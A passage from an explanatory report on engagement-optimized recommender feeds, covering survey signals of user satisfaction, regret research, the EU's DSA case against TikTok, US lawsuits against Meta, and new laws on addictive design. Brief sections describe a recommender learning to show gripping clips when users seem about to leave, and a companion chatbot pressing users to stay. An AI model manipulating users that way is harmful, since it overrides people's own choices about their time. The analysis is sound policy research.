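Ana's and Ben's visits follow the same pattern, so the model assigns the same value to her recipes and his feud. A feed that relied on the model would show Ben more of the feud. This error occurs only if the content affects his habit of opening the app. If he opened it at the bus stop regardless of what it had last shown him, those visits would belong in μ and wouldn't distort the estimate of his tastes.

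Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep returning to an app even when it doesn't serve their long-term goals, and say their model leaves out long-term addictive behavior. They expect the method to point in the right direction on average, because studies have found that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together. They also warn against simply maximizing the number of daily users, since a feed could do that by constantly keeping the impulsive pull strong.

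Long experiments give some support to the idea that people eventually leave content they don't value. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected such evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Facebook had removed many of its quality checks, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

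So return visits can expose some bad content if the company waits long enough. But clickbait disappoints people as soon as they open it, while Ben gets what he came for each time and has less reason to stop coming back.

### A survey question about coming back

Meta has also surveyed users. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a survey that appeared straight after a recommended video on a large social media platform. It asked some users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It asked other users whether the video was worth their time, or how well it matched their interests. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

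The researchers then tested whether a single survey answer helped predict if the person would watch videos on the platform the next day. Their baseline model already used the person's activity from the past four weeks and the same day, along with details of the video. The table shows the model's accuracy and its AUC, the share of pairs of one returning and one non-returning user that it ranked correctly.

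| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With match to interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

A five-point gain in accuracy is surprisingly large for an opinion about a single video. The answer may depend more on the person than on the video, since people who know they open the app every day may answer "very likely" after almost anything they don't dislike. That would also explain why the AUC rose most among users whose habits the platform had barely recorded.

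Most people never see the survey, so Meta trained another model to predict the answer for any user and video. Its inputs include the predicted chances of likes and other actions, the user's past engagement, the topic of the video and signs of dislike. In training, the researchers counted the two positive answers as yes and the two negative ones as no, and left out neutral answers. The feed raises a video's score if the predicted chance of a yes is above 76 percent and lowers it if the chance is below 38 percent. Meta set the lower threshold so that 60 percent of the videos below it would have received a no, which means that about 40 percent of demotions are mistakes by the survey's standard.

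In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, with a margin of error almost as large. The rate of likes rose by 0.17 percent, reported content fell by 1.4 percent, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 percent. The fall in complaints is the best evidence that users benefited, because no survey prompted people to complain. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that users benefit in the longer run, and that a question about one video doesn't cover the rest of the session.

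The researchers validated the survey partly by showing that it predicts return, so this evidence can't also show that return measures value. Ben could truthfully answer "very likely" after every episode of the feud. The paper treats the weak link between "worth your time" answers and next-day return as a reason to prefer the new question. But it could also mean that next-day return has little to do with whether people thought a video was worth their time. The older question may also be too easy to answer positively. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms struggle to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and "worth your time" doesn't separate somewhat worthwhile videos from very worthwhile ones.

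*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-click question that Kuaishou shows while a video is playing: "Are you satisfied with this video?" It appears only after the user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so the survey misses the quickest skips. The question appears on about 0.5 percent of views, and users answer it less than 2 percent of the time, which yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. The team trained a separate part of the ranking model on these answers so that the far more plentiful clicks and watch times wouldn't outweigh them.

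Kuaishou tested this for a week in two parts of its service. The measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 percent in one and 0.5 percent in the other, while time in the app rose by 0.4 and 0.3 percent, so satisfaction and use can rise together. However, the team had validated the survey question by checking that satisfied users also engaged more than usual with the video, and someone absorbed in a feud at one in the morning might well click "satisfied". A later Kuaishou paper, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), treats these answers as an approximately true measure of satisfaction, but its live results cover only retention, viewing and interaction.

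### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

In both companies' systems, survey answers only adjust a ranking that still relies heavily on behavior. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined what would happen if people's stated wishes decided the order. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and answered whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

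By this measure, the engagement ranking was only 0.06 standard deviations better than the chronological one, and for political tweets it was 0.18 worse. The tweets it selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Yet engagement ranking has a large effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. These users saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day. Several platforms also reported lower retention in such groups for months or years. A ranking can evidently bring people back more often while giving them little more of what they say they want.

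Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by the answers, counting yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement ranking, the new timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. The drop in partisan tweets came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side also became rarer, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A modified version, which broke ties in favor of the less hostile tweet, greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

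Nobody used the re-ranked timeline, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to it or regretted less of their time. About half of the available tweets came from the engagement ranking, and a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed. A platform would also have to predict nearly all the survey answers, which is difficult. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation.

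More recent data from X point to a similar gap. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 Americans about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts people followed tended to express the values they held, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation was −0.15 for posts the algorithm promoted. In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

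Part of the cause may be which behavior the company rewards. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A company could lower that weight without running a survey.

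### Questions that could reveal regret

Someone may want to see a tweet without wanting to spend the evening on Twitter. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, asked 17 Android users about whole visits. For a week, in a sample of phone sessions, study software prompted them to say why they had opened each app, then took a screenshot every five seconds. After eight in the evening, participants looked through the screenshots and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". The researchers waited until then because regret involves comparing what one did with what one could have done, which takes some reflection.

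Participants regretted sessions most when they had opened an app with no specific goal. On social media, they were most likely to regret viewing recommended content and comments. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60 percent of the time, and they regretted sessions slightly more when they strayed from their purpose. The participants were seventeen well-educated volunteers, each paid $200, so the results can't establish how common regret is. But the volunteers were able to answer questions about regret, and their answers varied with what they had been doing.

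The table shows how Ana and Ben might answer four questions.

| Question | When | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with this video? | During the video | Yes | Yes |
| Will you come back for more like this? | Straight after it | Very likely | Very likely |
| Would you rather have spent more time here today, less, or about the same? | That evening | About the same | Less |
| Do you want more of this next week, or less? | The next day | More | Less |

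The last two questions separate them because they are about time and future exposure and come after the pull of the video has worn off. They also avoid the word "regret", which might influence the answers, and let people ask for more.

Some platforms already ask users about their last session when they start the next one. The delay gives users time to reflect, but the question reaches them just after they have decided to open the app again, and it never reaches those who have quit. A company could instead message a random sample of users, including some who have quit, and show them what they watched, as Guo and colleagues did.

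A later answer can still be wrong, so the company would need to check it against something other than return visits. As in the earlier autoplay test, it could let Ben try a feed without the feud and see whether he kept it. If he kept it and was still glad a month later, his answer would be good evidence that the old visits had not benefited him.

Answers like these would be too rare to guide the choice of each video, but a company could use them to compare two rankings. Workshop participants said that most ranking changes affect general satisfaction too little to detect reliably, and one platform advised asking about something narrow. Suppose 20 percent of users wished they had spent less time under the old ranking and 21 percent under the new one. With about 25,000 answers from each group, a company would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Meta collected more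 than the roughly 50,000 answers needed when it asked people whether they would come back.

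## TikTok's feed and the European Union's case against it

In November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, reached the preliminary view that TikTok should stop using viewing time to recommend videos and rely more on what users say they want. In February, it had provisionally objected to TikTok's "addictive design", the Commission's term for features that it says foster compulsive use. TikTok rejects both sets of findings.

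### What TikTok learns from watching

Videos on TikTok's main feed, called For You, play automatically, so lingering on one is almost the same as watching it. Someone who stops swiping, for whatever reason, adds to that video's watch time.

TikTok (2023) says that its feed ranks videos by factors including likes, shares, comments and the accounts a person follows. Watching a longer video to the end is a strong sign of interest, while being in the same country as the video's creator is a weak one. If new users don't choose any topics, their first likes, comments and replays get the recommendations started. Netsafe's *Control your scroll on TikTok*, a leaflet for users, also lists watch time. Neither source gives the weight of each factor. TikTok tells users that the best way to shape the feed is "to simply use and enjoy the app", which assumes that people want more of whatever they watch.

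The New York Times reported on a leaked internal document that TikTok confirmed as genuine. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, the document gave the company's primary goal as adding daily users, and a flowchart showed that this growth depended mainly on time spent in the app and repeated use. TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* adds that the algorithm used likes, comments and how much of each video a person watched. The document is several years old, and TikTok may have changed its system since.

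In 2021, The Wall Street Journal tested the feed with automated accounts that signaled interest only by lingering on videos or rewatching them. As Business Insider reported, the Journal found that TikTok tracked both signals even when an account did not otherwise interact with a video, and that this could lead users toward extreme content. Amnesty International later ran its own tests. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes a child's account that went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok has disputed such findings and pointed to its content rules and user tools.

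The Journal's test is good evidence that lingering alone can change what the feed shows. It is weaker evidence about real people, because an automated account can linger on one subject indefinitely, while people have several interests at once and get bored. These sources show that the feed treats lingering as interest and responds with similar videos, but none of them shows that TikTok estimates when a user is about to leave, as Kuaishou does.

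### Internal documents from American lawsuits

Lawsuits in the United States have revealed more of TikTok's internal research. *Measuring Risk* (2026), a paper from KGI, a Georgetown University institute, compares documents from these cases with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok submitted in Europe. Both companies had studied how recommenders, notifications and other engagement-maximizing features contribute to prolonged use and to risks for minors. Their European assessments dealt mainly with harmful content and offered comparatively little evidence about design. KGI also asks whether the companies designed their safety features to reduce risk or to preserve engagement.

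The states and other plaintiffs chose these documents to support their claims, so documents more favorable to TikTok may be missing. This matters less for the comparison, because even a few internal studies of prolonged use show that the companies had looked into a risk they said little about in Europe.

TikTok spaces out similar videos on subjects that could do harm through repetition, a practice it calls dispersion. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on another internal review, which showed that TikTok had withheld design changes of this kind from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The control group gave TikTok a way to compare users who got the protection with users who didn't,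 but Nasca's inclusion doesn't establish what part the feed played in his death.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that the DSA neither prohibits nor defines addictive design. The case is based on two duties of the largest platforms. Article 34 requires them to identify, analyze and assess systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

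Article 34 of the DSA specifically requires a platform to consider how its recommender influences systemic risks. Two of the four categories of systemic risk concern behavioral addictions, according to Barhebréus's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. An EU official told RTÉ that platforms must also consider the best scientific evidence, and that several of TikTok's risk assessments had serious shortcomings in this respect.

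Other parts of the law overlap with these duties. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that Article 28 protects minors in general, and *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) cites Recital 67, which warns against practices that distort people's ability to make free and informed decisions. Such distortion is close to the manipulation discussed earlier, but the Commission can establish that TikTok assessed a risk badly without proving that the company manipulated anyone.

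### The February findings on addictive design

The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design almost two years later. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. The Commission argues that constantly "rewarding" users with new content feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". It cites research suggesting that this may lead to compulsive behavior and weaken self-control.

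In the Commission's view, TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (Daher, 2026) reports a Commission spokesperson's statement that TikTok was "by far" the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU used most after midnight, and that 7 percent of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. These figures give TikTok good reason to investigate, but they don't show how much of the use was compulsive, since a popular app will have many users at any hour, and some of those children may have wanted to spend that long on it.

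The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards inadequate. It said the screen-time tools don't seem to help people control their use, because they are easy to dismiss and create little friction, and that parental controls take time and skill to set up. But a reminder can be useful even if it is easy to dismiss. People in Meinhardt and colleagues' study often stopped within seconds of seeing a dismissible pop-up. A better test would be how much unwanted use TikTok's tools prevent. TikTok could measure this, and the Commission may have seen such measurements in the company's internal data, but its announcement doesn't include any.

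The Commission wants TikTok to redesign central parts of the app. Its examples include disabling infinite scroll "over time", adapting the recommender, and adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night. It didn't explain in February what adapting the recommender would involve.

### The November findings on rabbit holes

The findings of 6 November 2026 are much more specific about the feed. They concern "rabbit holes", in which a user repeatedly sees a narrowing range of harmful content. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as example subjects. Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. One such video may be harmless, but officials told Martin that hundreds or thousands in a row can damage a person's well-being.

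The argument depends on whether watching a video shows interest in it. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the Commission's press release at length, reports that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more. A person with an eating disorder may watch such a video to the end because it upsets them. The Commission also says that the system gives viewing time more weight than users' stated wishes, so pressing "Not interested" may not be enough to change the feed. Some of the Chinese app users Li and colleagues interviewed had the same complaint about other feeds.

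TikTok says that, to limit repetition, the For You feed generally won't show two videos in a row with the same sound or creator, and that it mixes in unfamiliar subjects. Users can also refresh their feed. The Commission found that the added variety doesn't reduce repetition enough and that a refresh helps only briefly. One possible reason, according to the Mozilla Foundation, is that a refresh doesn't delete the data TikTok holds, so old interests can return after a while.

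According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok accepted in its 2025 risk assessment that personalized recommendations can narrow what people see, that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules, and that recommenders may contribute to extended use. TikTok grouped these risks with others, such as dangerous challenges, and rated the whole group "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

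Isola objects that TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, while dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules. Even if TikTok removed every forbidden video, a user could still see five permitted videos about sadness in a row. The assessment also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it contains little about how often similar videos follow the first one a user watches or whether such runs keep people in the app longer. This criticism is persuasive. The "medium" rating could still be right, but TikTok didn't report enough information for anyone to check it.

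The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences in the feed and to stop using viewing time as an indicator. It also wants controls that are easier to find and regular tests of the algorithm. Dropping viewing time would prevent TikTok from recommending similar videos because someone paused on one in horror. It wouldn't help someone who also likes or searches for harmful videos. A teenager with an eating disorder might even ask for weight-loss videos, and the Commission counts likes among the signals that lead people into rabbit holes.

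The change would also deprive the feed of a lot of information, because people watch far more videos than they rate. TikTok would still have likes, shares, follows and searches, but its recommendations would probably get worse for people who seldom use them. A narrower remedy would be to let "Not interested" override viewing time on the subject concerned. This would respect the wishes of people who press the button but would not help those who never use it.

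### TikTok's reply and the possible fine

TikTok called the February findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". According to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*, it promised to challenge them "through every means available to us". In November it accused the Commission of making "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented how its platform works. It added that it had a strong record of protecting its community and gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok didn't identify in these statements the errors it believes the Commission made, but it will have to do so in its formal reply.

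TikTok has reasonable arguments on its side. The law sets no limit on repetition and doesn't specify how many minutes of use a screen-time tool has to prevent. Edward Taelman, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, told Daher that the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. A company could fairly ask at what point an attractive app becomes addictive, especially if people enjoy most of what they watch. The Commission also keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge whether its tests were fair, though TikTok itself has the right to examine the Commission's file and challenge the evidence in it.

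All the findings are preliminary. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, notes that TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its total worldwide annual turnover. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine could come in 2027. Neither TikTok nor its owner ByteDance publishes its worldwide revenue, so the maximum fine in euros is not public. For comparison, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules.

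### Whether the recommender or the scrolling causes compulsive use

In its February findings, the Commission treats the recommender as one of four features that together encourage compulsive use. It may not legally need to separate their effects, because it accuses TikTok of failing to assess and reduce a risk. But the remedy depends on which features cause the compulsive use. If people keep watching mainly because the next video starts by itself, changing how TikTok ranks videos would not help them much.

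To separate the effects of the ranking and the interface, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could randomly assign users to a feed ranked partly by viewing time or one ranked by stated preferences, and give half of each group endless scrolling and the other half a pause after every ten videos. They would then measure how many minutes per day people went past a limit they had chosen beforehand. The table shows invented results.

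| Ranking | Endless scrolling | Pause after every ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Partly by viewing time | 40 | 20 |
| By stated preferences | 25 | 15 |

Changing the ranking while keeping endless scrolling saves 15 minutes, and adding pauses while keeping the original ranking saves 20. Making both changes saves 25 minutes rather than 35, because some of the unwanted minutes occur only when the next video is gripping and nothing interrupts the scrolling. Neither feature alone causes those minutes. The benefit of changing the ranking therefore depends on whether TikTok has already added pauses. If it has, a new ranking saves only five more minutes.

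The Commission has not published a description of an experiment like this. The evidence it listed in February consists of TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to questions, existing research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioral addiction. This evidence can support the claim that the four features are risky in combination, but it could show the recommender's separate effect only if the internal data included suitable tests.

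Officials told Martin that the November case concerned the recommendation system, which chooses what the videos are about, rather than notifications or endless scrolling. They said they had analyzed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and had enough information without access to the exact algorithm. That is plausible for showing that the feed narrows, because investigators can compare what people watch with what the feed then recommends. But a narrow feed is a different harm from compulsive use. Someone might see 20 distressing videos in a row and close the app, while another person might scroll for hours through a varied feed and regret it.

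Other research makes it likely that ranking increases app use. Kim and Lee's experiment with similar videos and Twitter's long-running chronological group both support this, but neither shows that the additional use was compulsive.

TikTok's control group may be the closest thing to the missing experiment. If the company assigned people to it at random and gave them the same interface as everyone else, differences in late-night use or in how often people opened the app would show how dispersion affected their habits. The comparison would test only the spacing of sensitive videos, not the use of viewing time in general. The Commission says it obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, but it hasn't disclosed whether these include results from the control group.

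## Laws and lawsuits over addictive design

The European Commission can object to TikTok's feed under the Digital Services Act (DSA), even though the law doesn't define addictive design. American juries have also decided related cases without a definition. Three newer texts, one from California and two from the Commission, try to specify which designs are unacceptable. Some of these rules would cover a recommender that has learned to show a special clip whenever a user seems more likely to leave, while others mainly cover visible features such as infinite scroll.

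### Juries and a settlement in the United States

In March 2026, two juries found against Meta within days of each other. A New Mexico jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its apps were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their apps negligently and that this had contributed to the mental health problems of a young woman who had used them since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

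Under negligence law, a company can be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if no law forbids the specific feature. A company that trained a feed to keep users from leaving and never checked what the feed had learned might well have been careless. But a plaintiff must show that the carelessness harmed them in particular. If they claim the feed showed them a special clip to keep them from leaving, proving it would probably require the company's records of what it showed them and when. Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, is another obstacle. This gives plaintiffs a reason to focus on features like autoplay, because a complaint about which videos the feed chose can look like a complaint about the videos themselves.

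A deception case depends on what the company told the public. A company would be vulnerable to such a claim if it said it didn't rank videos to keep people watching while training its recommender to do that. It would be harder to sue for deception if it had said nothing on the subject, even if its recommender behaved the same way.

In the August 2026 trial at which the head of Instagram testified about break reminders, the states complained about both design and what Meta had told the public. The trial effectively ended on 26 August with a deal that Bomey (2026), in *Meta agrees to massive settlement with states over child safety*, describes as multibillion-dollar. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion. Meta also agreed to change both of its main apps, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states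 in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). One change is the reminder that teenagers must get after every 15 minutes.

The settlement binds only Meta. The reminder requirement does not restrict how content is ranked, so a recommender could comply with it and still show the special clip in the fourteenth minute.

### The Commission's findings on Facebook and Instagram

In July 2026, five months after provisionally objecting to TikTok's addictive design, the Commission issued preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram. It had already provisionally found in April that Meta did too little to assess and reduce the risk of children under 13 using the two apps, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026), published in mid-July,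 lists the same four addictive features that the Commission had named in the TikTok case.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers behavior that a recommender learns, because it requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create. If Meta's recommender had learned to respond to signs that a teenager was about to leave, Meta would have to consider whether this encouraged compulsive use. Meta could keep the behavior if it showed that the risk was small or that its safeguards worked.

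The Commission has also published non-binding guidelines on protecting minors, which suggest that platforms turn off by default the features that can contribute to excessive use. The KIDS Act would make some of these suggestions binding.

### California's ban on personalized feeds for under-16s

Under California's AB 1709, the platforms it covers may not offer anyone under 16 "addictive features" such as autoplay and personalized feeds, according to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that supported the law. Platforms may still give these users accounts without the features. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, along with other child safety bills that included restrictions on chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). No legislator voted against AB 1709.

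MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Ban On 'Addictive' Social Media Features* (2026) lists algorithmically recommended content as the first of these features. An older California law, SB 976 of 2024, defines an addictive feed as one that recommends, selects or prioritizes users' posts based even partly on information about the user or the user's device. It exempts search results and posts the user has expressly asked for, among other things. The law requires companies to get a parent's consent before showing minors such a feed.

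A rule restricting personalized feeds for minors easily covers a clip chosen to keep a user who is losing interest. To detect that a 14-year-old is losing interest, the recommender has to use information about that 14-year-old, such as a run of quick skips. The state would only have to show that the feed was personalized, not that the system predicted exits, that anyone intended it to, or that the teenager regretted staying.

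The same simplicity makes the rule broad. It doesn't distinguish between clips a teenager is glad to have seen and clips they regret watching, and it also bars a feed that uses someone's history to find better pottery videos. A feed that is the same for everyone would presumably remain legal even if its editors filled it with the most gripping clips they could find. The protection ends when a user turns sixteen.

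Rijo (2026), in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*, reports that only the state can enforce the California law, so families can't sue under it. At the maximum fine of $50,000 per child, a platform that showed personalized feeds to 10,000 children would owe $500 million.

### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents it mainly as a limit on children under 15 opening their own accounts on certain social media and video platforms, but much of the text is about design. In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the legal scholar Stephan Dreyer points out that the act regulates how services work and hardly touches their content, which lets the EU treat it as a single-market matter and leave judgments about content to member states.

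Article 9 contains the central rule on addictive design. In Galissaire's summary, it forbids companies to design or run social media and video platforms in any way "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use" by minors. The article gives examples:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
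- pressure to return regularly or lose benefits

Because Article 9 includes the words "or likely", a regulator could judge a learned policy by its effects on minors, without deciding what the system intended or what its designers knew. As the discussion of manipulation showed, it can be hard to decide whether a system trained by reinforcement learning intends anything, and its designers may not have known what it would learn. The rule also covers how a company runs its service, which helps because a recommender can learn to act on signs of disengagement long after its designers have finished.

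The regulator could use the company's own logs to determine how much use the special clip added, but would still have to decide when use becomes excessive. If the clip turns a 10-minute session into a 15-minute one, few people would object. If it does so ten times a night, the extra 50 minutes might count as excessive.

Article 6, which sets the age limit, uses a different test. Dreyer explains that children under 15 can't have their own accounts on services with certain risky features. These include recommenders based on profiling, recommendations from beyond the accounts a person follows, livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, and designs that encourage heavy use. A recommender that estimates when a particular child will leave relies on profiling, so it would trigger the limit whether or not it kept anyone watching. A platform without any of these features could admit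 younger users, but Dreyer notes that every large platform today has at least one. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

Parents could set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, with use of each service limited to an hour a day. They could lower the limit but not raise it. Unlike a ban on a specific feature, this cap limits what any recommender can gain by holding these users' attention, whatever method it uses. But the cap doesn't distinguish time well spent from time wasted, and a recommender could still learn to keep the child on the service for the full time allowed.

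The design rules apply to every user unless the company has established that the user is over 18, so an adult who declined an age check would also get the protected version. The proposal also covers AI companions and general chatbots.

### The Digital Fairness Act and its off switch

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adults as well. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital services. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

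Article 17 is the proposal's main rule on addictive design. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it lists autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions" among the features that can lead people to use a service compulsively or too much. A streak is a count of consecutive days of use that ends when the user misses one. Companies could keep these features but, for the most part, would have to let people switch them off. The proposal is stricter elsewhere. It would forbid ten deceptive designs outright and, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Digital Fairness Act*, ban loot boxes (paid random prizes in games) for minors.

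These examples don't include a ranking policy that responds to how likely a user is to leave. If "certain AI interactions" means conversations, the phrase fits a companion chatbot better than a feed. Even a generous reading of Article 17 would only let users turn the behavior off, and they would have to know about it to want to do so.

Switching off the named features might also increase the reward a recommender can get from its choice of clips. If someone turns off autoplay, each new video takes a tap, and the user leaves sooner. A recommender still rewarded for every video watched will be optimized to recover those views, and may learn that people tap more often after a video that ends on a cliffhanger. The company would have respected the user's choice about autoplay while its recommender undid part of the effect. A regulator might try to apply Article 29, which forbids conduct that undermines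 compliance with the digital rules. The company could answer that it had built a working switch and that nobody had programmed the recommender to favor cliffhangers.

### When continuing to scroll is a "transactional decision"

Article 3(3) of the proposal could reach further than Article 17. It clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", which consolidates how the existing directive has come to be interpreted, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

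Under the directive's test for unfairness, a company distorts consumers' behavior if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The typical transactional decision is a purchase. If staying on a free feed also counts as one, a company cannot argue that users who buy nothing make no decision it could distort. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the proposal carries over the substance of the old directive, including its general ban on unfair practices.

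In the worked example of the engaged and fading user, a fading user left with probability 0.40 after an ordinary clip and 0.10 after the special one. Among 100 fading users, the special clip keeps 30 who would have left after an ordinary one. The company's own exit estimates would be good evidence that these people decided to stay because of the special clip.

That meets only half of the test, because a very good video would also keep people who had been about to leave. A regulator would also have to show that the clip impaired viewers' ability to decide. This is the first of the rules that could treat the two clips in the example differently. People who were pleased with what they watched presumably made a decision they could stand by. People who couldn't look away from an ugly quarrel, and later wished they had gone to bed, have a better claim that the feed impaired their ability to decide.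 To prove that, a regulator would need evidence that viewers regretted watching.

Article 10 may offer a more direct route. It would ban running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or materially distorts their economic behavior (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The DSA has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer law already regulates. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. It is debatable whether a ranking policy counts as part of the interface. The DSA defines an interface to include any software, which would help a regulator if courts read the new law the same way.

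Companion chatbots are an easier case because the ten forbidden designs include repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. A chatbot that keeps asking a user to stay after they say good night seems to fit, although the drafters may have been thinking of people trying to cancel a subscription.

The law also gives extra protection to vulnerable consumers. The proposal extends this protection to people in circumstances grave enough to impair their judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the change because vulnerability isn't fixed by age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal lists exhaustion and loneliness among the conditions that can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. A recommender that detects fading attention may be detecting exhaustion. But tiredness at one in the morning is common, and a court might not find it grave enough to qualify.

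The table shows how the main design rule in each text would treat two familiar features and the special clip.

| | AB 1709, under 16 | KIDS Act, Article 9, under 18 | Digital Fairness Act, Article 17, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Banned | Banned without meaningful breaks | Allowed with an off switch |
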